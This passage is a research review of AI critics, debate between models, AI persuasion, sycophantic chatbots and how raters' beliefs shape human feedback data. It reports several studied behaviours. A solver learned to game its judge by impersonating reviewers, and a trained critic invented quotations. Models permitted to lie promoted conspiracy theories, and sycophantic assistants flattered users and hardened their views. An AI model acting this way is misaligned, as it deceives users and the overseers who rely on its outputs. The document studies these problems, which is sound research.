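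One response is to train a second system to find faults, as Saunders and colleagues did in 2022 for summaries of short texts. They paid people to write summaries, point out flaws in a model's summaries, and judge whether other criticisms were valid, then trained one model to imitate all three tasks. In the main experiment, a person reviewing a summary saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by how helpful it predicted each would be, and could adopt any of them with a click.

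Reviewers found about 50 per cent more faults with this help. To check that the faults were real, the researchers had asked some summary writers to plant an error, such as writing that soldiers took away a girl's mother when in the story they took her father. Reviewers without help found 27 per cent of the planted errors, and those with help found 45 per cent. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, at 73 and 71 per cent.

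These figures measure how many faults people found, which is only part of judging an answer. With help, reviewers criticised 78 per cent of the model's summaries instead of 54 per cent, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra faults were minor, and people who read a list of small faults may mark down a good summary as readily as a bad one. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a more direct test, in which they asked people to choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with the consensus of five unaided people. Human critiques improved accuracy significantly. Model critiques improved it only slightly, which could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling.

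OpenAI took the idea further with CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also tried to insert bugs that an existing AI critic would sometimes miss. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew the bug, they could tell a critique that found the real problem from one that merely sounded expert. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings, much as developers train a chatbot on raters' choices.

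CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred AI critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, second raters who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially 24 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques. Part of that difference is expected because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers, and there was no answer key to show how many of the new low ratings were deserved.

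CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. It was hard to reduce these false alarms without missing real bugs, because a critic that lists more problems will include more real ones and more imaginary ones. People who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews that were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but had fewer false alarms. They often deleted comments and less often added any. This division of labour works well when the person can check each complaint, as a programmer can by running the code.

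McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critiques led to better training. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the labels and therefore the model, but noted that this might fail because critics could remove some human biases and introduce new ones that all raters share. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives an example of how this could happen. Four people who saw the same AI critique of a submission rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove anything, but if a critique does anchor its readers in this way, adding more raters will not average out its mistakes.

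### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested what a critic needs to improve a weaker judge's verdicts. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of that model acted as critic by saying whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the solution and the arguments for it but had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

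They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges with a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The critic raised the score substantially in three pairs and had no significant effect in two. Where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

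In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the two were about equally good. The judges also behaved differently. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem on its own instead of summarising what the other models had said.

| Judge | Checked for itself, no critic | Checked for itself, with critic | Gain in score |
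|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | 16 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | not significant |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | not significant |

The last two judges checked much less once they had a critic's comments to read. Like the people who followed GPT-4's research suggestions, they received extra material for checking an answer but judged it no better.

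The results fit the two conditions for a usable advantage: the critic is better than the judge, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The successful pairs also had the most capable models overall. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes the rule as a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs.

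Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed all the later speeches, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent adviser who argued for a solution still left judges less accurate than debate did, so the benefit probably came from an independent check and not from more text to read. For labelling answers, one critique may therefore be a simpler substitute for a debate. But the accuracy of judges who had a good critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a wrong critique will presumably mislead them to a similar degree.

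### What critics learn to do

The critics in those experiments were not trained for the role. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted a solution, and the critic when the judge rejected it.

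Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By about a third of the way through training, roughly 90 per cent of its answers included text impersonating the judge or another reviewer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and then stayed close to that peak. The stability matters more than the slightly higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

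The critic's behavior was less reassuring. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers limited the judge's reasoning, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. In this setting, a rebuttal from the solver improved the judge's verdicts, in contrast to the finding that later speeches add nothing for judges who check. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

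When a critic objects to everything, the judge can learn only from the content of its objections, and a judge with a strong prior belief is most likely to make mistakes when evaluating that content.

In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues attribute the slow progress to a judge that was hard to sway or to noisy feedback, and conclude that persuading a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. This is an interpretation, since they did not compare these skills directly, but it fits an earlier finding by Saunders and colleagues that models could often detect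 that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw.

If they are right, critics will be better at stopping judges from accepting false answers than at getting them to accept true ones. The human debate experiments suggest the same, since the main benefit of having an opponent was that fewer judges abandoned right answers.

### Critiques for judges with opinions

A critique that only lists faults can correct a judge's mistake only if the answer under review contains the same mistake. Otherwise, it could amplify the mistake. Tom thinks the lower speed limit did not reduce injuries. If an AI system wrongly agrees with him, a critic can point out that the bypass opened too late to explain the fall in injuries, which removes one of his reasons for doubting the limit. But if the AI system rightly says that the limit worked, every fault the critic lists gives Tom another reason to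 reject the answer, even when the fault is real. A critic that can also endorse an answer might avoid this problem, although an endorsement gives Tom little to check.

This is a prediction, because no published study appears to have measured human raters' beliefs about a subject before giving them written critiques. The critique experiments used summaries and code, on which few people have firm opinions. A proper test would need right and wrong answers on both sides of a contested question, so that researchers could calculate correction and loss rates separately for raters who agreed with each answer and those who disagreed.

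The closest evidence comes from an experiment on news headlines, *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025). People of known political leaning rated headlines that ChatGPT had labelled on a range from "accurate" to "inaccurate". The labels had a very large effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were. The effect varied with political leaning, and the study interprets this as a sign that people filter AI feedback through their prior beliefs. The published statistics suggest this filtering was slight, since the labels account for roughly a third of the variation in ratings and their interaction with political leaning accounts for less than 1 per cent.

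People also sharply lowered their ratings of headlines that favoured their own side when ChatGPT labelled those headlines inaccurate. This is evidence against the idea that partisans accept AI feedback only when it suits them. But the labels came with no argument to examine, so people were deferring to ChatGPT, and a mistaken label would probably have changed their ratings just as much.

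## Conversations with AI on contested topics

The ChatGPT labels in the headline experiment changed partisans' ratings without giving reasons. In a conversation, an AI system can give reasons and answer replies, so people who change their minds may be persuaded by the reasons rather than deferring to the AI. Researchers have run such conversations with tens of thousands of people, mostly to measure persuasion. They have studied firmly held beliefs, which debate researchers have mostly avoided, and assistants that take the person's side.

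### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation by responding to that evidence. A comparison group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. The drop also occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

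The model could answer the specific point that had persuaded each person. For example, someone may think that explosives brought down the twin towers because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The model could reply that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, which addresses that argument more directly than a general defence of the official account. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 claims the model made and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model did not reduce belief in the few theories that were true.

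The result is unlikely to be due to people deferring to a machine. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a later finding that belief fell whether or not people recognised the adviser as AI.

But a 20 per cent drop takes someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and that person still believes the theory. The model also almost always argued for the truth, so the experiment couldn't show whether people were responding to the truth or to a skilled persuader.

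### Arguing for and against the same theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and only 2 per cent true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always on the correct side.

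| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o could lie, it promoted theories about as well as it debunked them, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok changed people's beliefs slightly more when promoting the theories than when debunking them, while Gemini changed them more when debunking. Across the models, debunking did not consistently produce a larger average change in belief than promotion.

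Large changes, however, were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points in that condition, compared with 7 per cent when the model argued in favour. Misleading arguments made many people slightly more inclined to believe the theory, while accurate ones led a smaller number to give it up. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

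People's opinions of the model did not protect them from its influence. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.8 when it debunked it. They also thought the promoting model gave them more new information, and found it about as unbiased as the debunking one. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting model seemed more collaborative because it affirmed people's suspicions, since they had chosen theories they already found partly credible.

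These results don't refute the central hypothesis of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because nobody in the conversations refuted the lies. They do suggest that when one system speaks alone, telling the truth gives it little inherent advantage in persuading people. In the COVID-19 experiment, however, unopposed consultants persuaded judges more often when they argued for the truth, perhaps because they drew on real web pages, whereas the models discussing conspiracy theories could invent evidence.

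### What happened when someone answered the lies

At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the promoting model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had been before either conversation. The same procedure in the second experiment lowered belief by 15 points, to about 3 points below the starting level.

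An AI system can therefore undo the effect of another's lies, as debate requires. But a debate judge gets much less help than these participants did. The experimenters had told them which system was lying, whereas in a debate each side can accuse the other. The rebuttal also came last, and no system used a final rebuttal to attack the true arguments. Rahman and colleagues' debates are closer to a fair test because both sides faced an opponent. In those debates, opposition weakened false arguments more than true ones.

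### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people using only truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its case for the theories fell from 23 per cent in the second experiment to 6 per cent. GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed.

Much of debunking's advantage came from how the model behaved rather than from people's ability to recognise a bad argument. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and it often argued the opposite as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have argued whichever side they assigned, the advantage for debunking was about 3 points,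 roughly half the overall gap, and only just statistically significant.

Accurate claims could still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the promoting model raised belief by 11 to 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 points in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A consultant who tells Tom about the new bypass but not when it opens is paltering, and requiring genuine quotations would not prevent this.

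The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models then available, with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the conspiracy theory in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations, and between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 argued for it in only 21 per cent. More often it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. This behaviour protects people talking to GPT-5.2, but a debate scheme requires some system to argue for the wrong answer, or at least to be willing to argue for it when the system thinks it is right.

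The same people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the model had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for the theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. People's private beliefs had moved about as far in one direction as in the other, so they seem to have been more careful about what they would vouch for in public. Judges might show similar caution because other people rely on their verdicts, but they usually don't have to put their names to them.

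### Why AI systems persuade

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, but the largest study of AI persuasion covers ordinary politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each model used one of eight strategies to move the person toward an assigned position. The strategies included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence.

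Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals did worse than that instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. This agrees with the conspiracy experiments, in which the models also made many claims, an average of 35 per conversation.

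When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more factual claims, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also more persuasive and less accurate than one from August 2024. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of the claims made by that combination were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation.

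The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, probably because a model that says as much as possible runs short of true things to say. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive either, so false claims apparently persuaded listeners as well as true ones did.

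If judges respond to the number of claims, debaters that learn from their verdicts will make more claims. Kenton and colleagues' critic similarly won nearly every time by writing at length. Word limits, such as the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' debates, may therefore curb this tactic as well as save the judge time.

People who disagreed at the start moved furthest, which is further evidence against the backfire effect. They had more room to move, but the comparison with a control group rules out the possibility that their extreme answers would have drifted toward the middle anyway. The changes were less durable than those in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, with 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remaining a month after people talked with GPT-4o. Political opinions depend partly on values, and a conversation full of facts may shift those only briefly.

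*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive. So a judge who wants a strong case against an AI system's answer will probably have to get it from another AI system.

### How people respond to an AI that disagrees

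Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent. One reason may be that people argue less with a machine than with a person.

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino and a co-author had an AI try to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or another person. They report that people who thought they were talking to an AI wrote fewer sentences with "but" or "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position and were more persuaded. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so those who argue less have fewer new reasons to resist persuasion.

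Tomaino explains the difference by suggesting that people enjoy changing someone's mind and assume that an AI's mind can't be changed. When the researchers said that the AI was open to persuasion, people argued with it more, and its advantage over a partner presented as human shrank. The same happened when people had the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer.

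In consultancy, a judge who tries to win the argument may strengthen a prior belief, whether or not the consultant is right. Designers want judges to challenge the consultant rather than take its word, and Tomaino's account suggests that judges should do this by asking for evidence instead of rebutting the consultant. Someone who reads a finished debate can't reply to either side, so findings about how persuasive conversation is may overstate how much a transcript would change the reader's mind.

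A friendly manner can make people even less wary. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, also tested ways to get people to check the answers. A warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. Nearly half clicked when it was optional. Some of them may have been suspicious already, so the difference in trust may overstate the effect of checking.

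### Assistants that take the person's side

In the studies so far, researchers chose which side the AI system took, but a sycophantic assistant takes the user's side. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After a brief conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were surer of them. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People also saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased.

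The researchers separated a sycophantic chatbot's praise for a person's opinion from its selection of facts that support that opinion. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the praise made the conversation more enjoyable. People's views hardened for much the same reason that others had abandoned conspiracy theories: the facts they heard mostly supported one side.

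Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly. They used a classic puzzle in which people see 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind the numbers, which in this case was that all three must be even. A person might first guess "even numbers going up by two", and a sycophantic chatbot might offer 8-10-12 as the next example because it fits that guess.

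Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20. Only 8 sequences fit the guess, while 1,000 fit the true rule, since it allows any order and repeated numbers. If 8-10-12 were a random example, it would be 125 times as likely under the guess as under the true rule, and the person would be right to become almost certain of the guess. But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because of the guess and would have chosen it whichever rule was true, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the person has learned nothing about which rule is true.

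Batista and Griffiths prove a general version. In their model, many people each propose a rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, and a chatbot draws its example from whatever rule they propose. Examples then appear exactly as often as people's existing beliefs predict, so on average those beliefs don't move toward the truth or away from it. Each individual, however, keeps seeing examples that fit one rule and grows more confident in it. The people in the model have no confirmation bias, and their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to what they had said.

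An experiment with 557 people produced the expected pattern. Over three rounds, they saw sequences from one of five chatbots.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about sequences, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
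| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Unmodified GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence about as much as the openly sycophantic versions did, and was no more helpful to them. More people dropped out of the random condition than the confirming one, but even if every dropout is counted as a failure, about 25 per cent of people in the random condition found the rule.

A chatbot that chose examples to contradict every guess helped only about half as many people as random examples did. Its examples still depended on what the person had said. This suggests that judges may benefit more from evidence gathered without regard to their opinion than from evidence selected to oppose it. However, the experiment tested only one puzzle, and a debater would also explain why its counterexample matters.

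### Quarrels with other people

The strongest evidence of harm from agreeable assistants is about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models' answers supported the poster 51 per cent of the time.

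The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, and the effects were larger. In messages to the other person, 75 per cent of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

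People couldn't readily detect the problem and rated both kinds of chatbot equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). One reply endorsed the behavior of a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and referred to his "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much. The replies in that experiment were one-way messages, so the result fits Tomaino's finding that an AI has no special advantage when people can't argue back.

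Cheng and colleagues, however, had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether the endorsing chatbot hardened people's views, the disapproving one corrected them, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes both a neutral and a challenging chatbot to separate such effects, but it mainly studies how people come to feel about talking with other humans.

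### When an agreeable assistant narrows disagreement

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) added the missing comparison with people who received no advice, and its result surprised most experts. In the study, 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included forecasting share prices, updating a probability, dividing money with a stranger and deciding whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked with a chatbot before deciding or decided straight away.

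The chatbot was sycophantic. It raised 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10 tasks, and the gap widened in only one. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82 per cent expected people to move apart.

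Talking with the chatbot also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with right answers. People moved further from their original leaning when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and more objective facts. Longer conversations made no difference, and flattery did not make criticism easier to accept.

A more sycophantic version of the chatbot narrowed the gap less, but left people no further apart than having no chatbot did. To check whether their standard chatbot was unusually restrained, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that the standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as average.

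They think that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Someone who knows that a chatbot always finds two arguments for whatever they say can ignore those two and pay attention to the rest. Batista and Griffiths' proof relies on the opposite assumption, that people take the chatbot's examples at face value. Both assumptions could be true of different people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

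The conflicting results mostly make sense if people respond to the specific evidence an assistant gives, rather than to whether it agrees with them. Suppose Tom tells a chatbot that he doubts the speed limit prevented injuries. If it praises his scepticism and then mentions that injuries fell much less in similar cities, he has received good evidence against his view despite the praise. If it tells him only about the bypass, he has received evidence for his view and will become surer of it, even if he ignores the praise.

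Political conversations fit this account reasonably well. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, and that only models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. A chatbot probably has less chance to correct someone about a personal conflict. It can look up injury rates, but its only information about a quarrel comes from one of the people in it. The number puzzle is similar, since the person can learn about the rule only through the chatbot's examples.

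### Whether people want to be agreed with

Many people prefer an assistant that validates them, even though it helps them less. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return for similar advice. In an experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the experiment, people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed answers. The popular model had similar effects to the validating one.

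Longer answers are not necessarily better, and Hall and Hart did not measure whether people made better decisions. If Tomaino is right, some of the extra writing may have been new reasons people thought of for their original view.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. This is consistent with the other experiments, which compared agreement with disapproval or challenge, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a good deal of agreement with even more. People may like about as much agreement as current models give them, which is still enough to cause problems if developers train models on such preferences.

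### From a conversation to a verdict

The participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation. None were evaluators, and most had no duty to decide anything for anyone else. An evaluator has a question to answer and usually a standard to apply, such as whether the evidence supports a claim. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with political opinions, many of which are neither correct nor incorrect, and Cheng and colleagues relied on the opinion of a Reddit forum to determine who was in the wrong. Correction and loss rates have little meaning in such cases.

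Paying judges for accuracy might change the results, but not necessarily for the better. It gives them a reason to check claims and give up a comfortable belief, but also a reason to copy an adviser that is usually right, as many of Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Batista and Griffiths paid everyone $1.10 whether or not they found the rule, so their experiment can't show whether people would have been more suspicious of examples that agreed with them if their pay had depended on finding it.

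How many verdicts an average change in belief corrects depends on how strongly people believed at the start. Costello and colleagues' participants started at about 55 out of 100 on average, so a 12-point drop could correct many verdicts among people like them but very few among committed believers.

Their choice of unsure people leaves open the more serious question of what happens when a model with permission to lie takes a firm believer's side. The 2024 experiment showed that a model using facts can weaken a firmly held false belief, but no comparable experiment has tested this other case. Costello and colleagues list the entrenchment of believers among the next things to study.

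## Raters' beliefs in human feedback

A rater's choice between two answers becomes training data and can change what a model tells everyone else, whereas a person who talks to a chatbot usually changes only their own mind. Raters normally choose without help, so their beliefs can influence the model before any critique or debate. How strongly those beliefs affect the data depends mostly on what the raters are judging.

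### Judging offensive posts

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing. The researchers didn't define offensiveness because they wanted people's own perceptions. The raters also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including those on a standard scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

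Raters who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale thought the anti-Black posts were less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Ratings of how racist these posts were also correlated with conservative politics (−0.44) and with the belief that hate speech does harm (+0.53). Scores on the racist-beliefs scale thus account for about a third of the variation between raters on the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 per cent on the posts in African American English.

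The figure of a third is probably higher than it would be for ordinary labels, because each rater's score was an average over five posts, which cancels out much of the error from careless rating. Some posts, such as "Where is white history month?", also express the very attitudes that the scale measures, so the ratings and the scale may partly measure the same thing. In a second study, closer to normal labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings of racism. The association looked much weaker, though the two studies used different statistics.

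Sap and colleagues then compared these ratings with the scores of PerspectiveAPI, a widely used commercial program for detecting toxic language. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this analysis a pilot.

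### Judging chatbots' answers

Chatbot developers mostly need to know which of several answers people prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" to rate up to four replies to their opening message. The researchers asked them to discuss their values in some conversations and subjects that divide their community in others, so abortion, religion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict came up often.

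The models' ranking depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. PaLM 2 dropped four places when only Americans' ratings counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not when people could choose any topic, while Claude 2 did the reverse. No model satisfied a majority, and even the one Americans chose most often had only a 45 per cent chance of beating three randomly chosen rivals.

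Some of this variation arises because different people ask different questions. Kirk and colleagues looked at groups of people who had asked nearly the same question and found that their preferences still differed. One group, which had asked whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious people, too few to show whether the ratings followed belief. Formatting, length and refusals explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores across the dataset. The rest includes differences in answer quality and inconsistency in the ratings, so it can't all be attributed to belief.

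On everyday requests, style matters more. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several raters compared the same pair of answers. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39 per cent of the 10,000 pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent of the 12,000 pairs in the other. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements to identify their causes, and some had more than one.

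| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one case, raters disagreed about which of two answers better explained whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Moral views probably mattered more when a model refused to help, as when one declined to list acceptable physical ways to discipline a pet. Zhang and colleagues did not measure raters' beliefs, so political or moral views could have influenced some choices that looked like matters of style.

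### Belief, vague instructions and carelessness

No study divides disagreement neatly into these three causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, show what a researcher would need to do so. They write each label as a sum:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + the rater's usual tendency + error of the moment.

Strong prior beliefs, expertise and a habit of reading the instructions in a particular way all contribute to a rater's usual tendency. Carelessness and tiredness contribute to momentary errors. These two influences are hard to tell apart if each rater sees each item only once. A rater who sees the same item again will usually repeat a label that came from a tendency but not one that came from a slip.

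Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

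The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 57 per cent of these the rater had no real opinion to express. For example, one person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 32 per cent, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, for instance about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. Another 9 per cent looked like inattention or confusion about the task.

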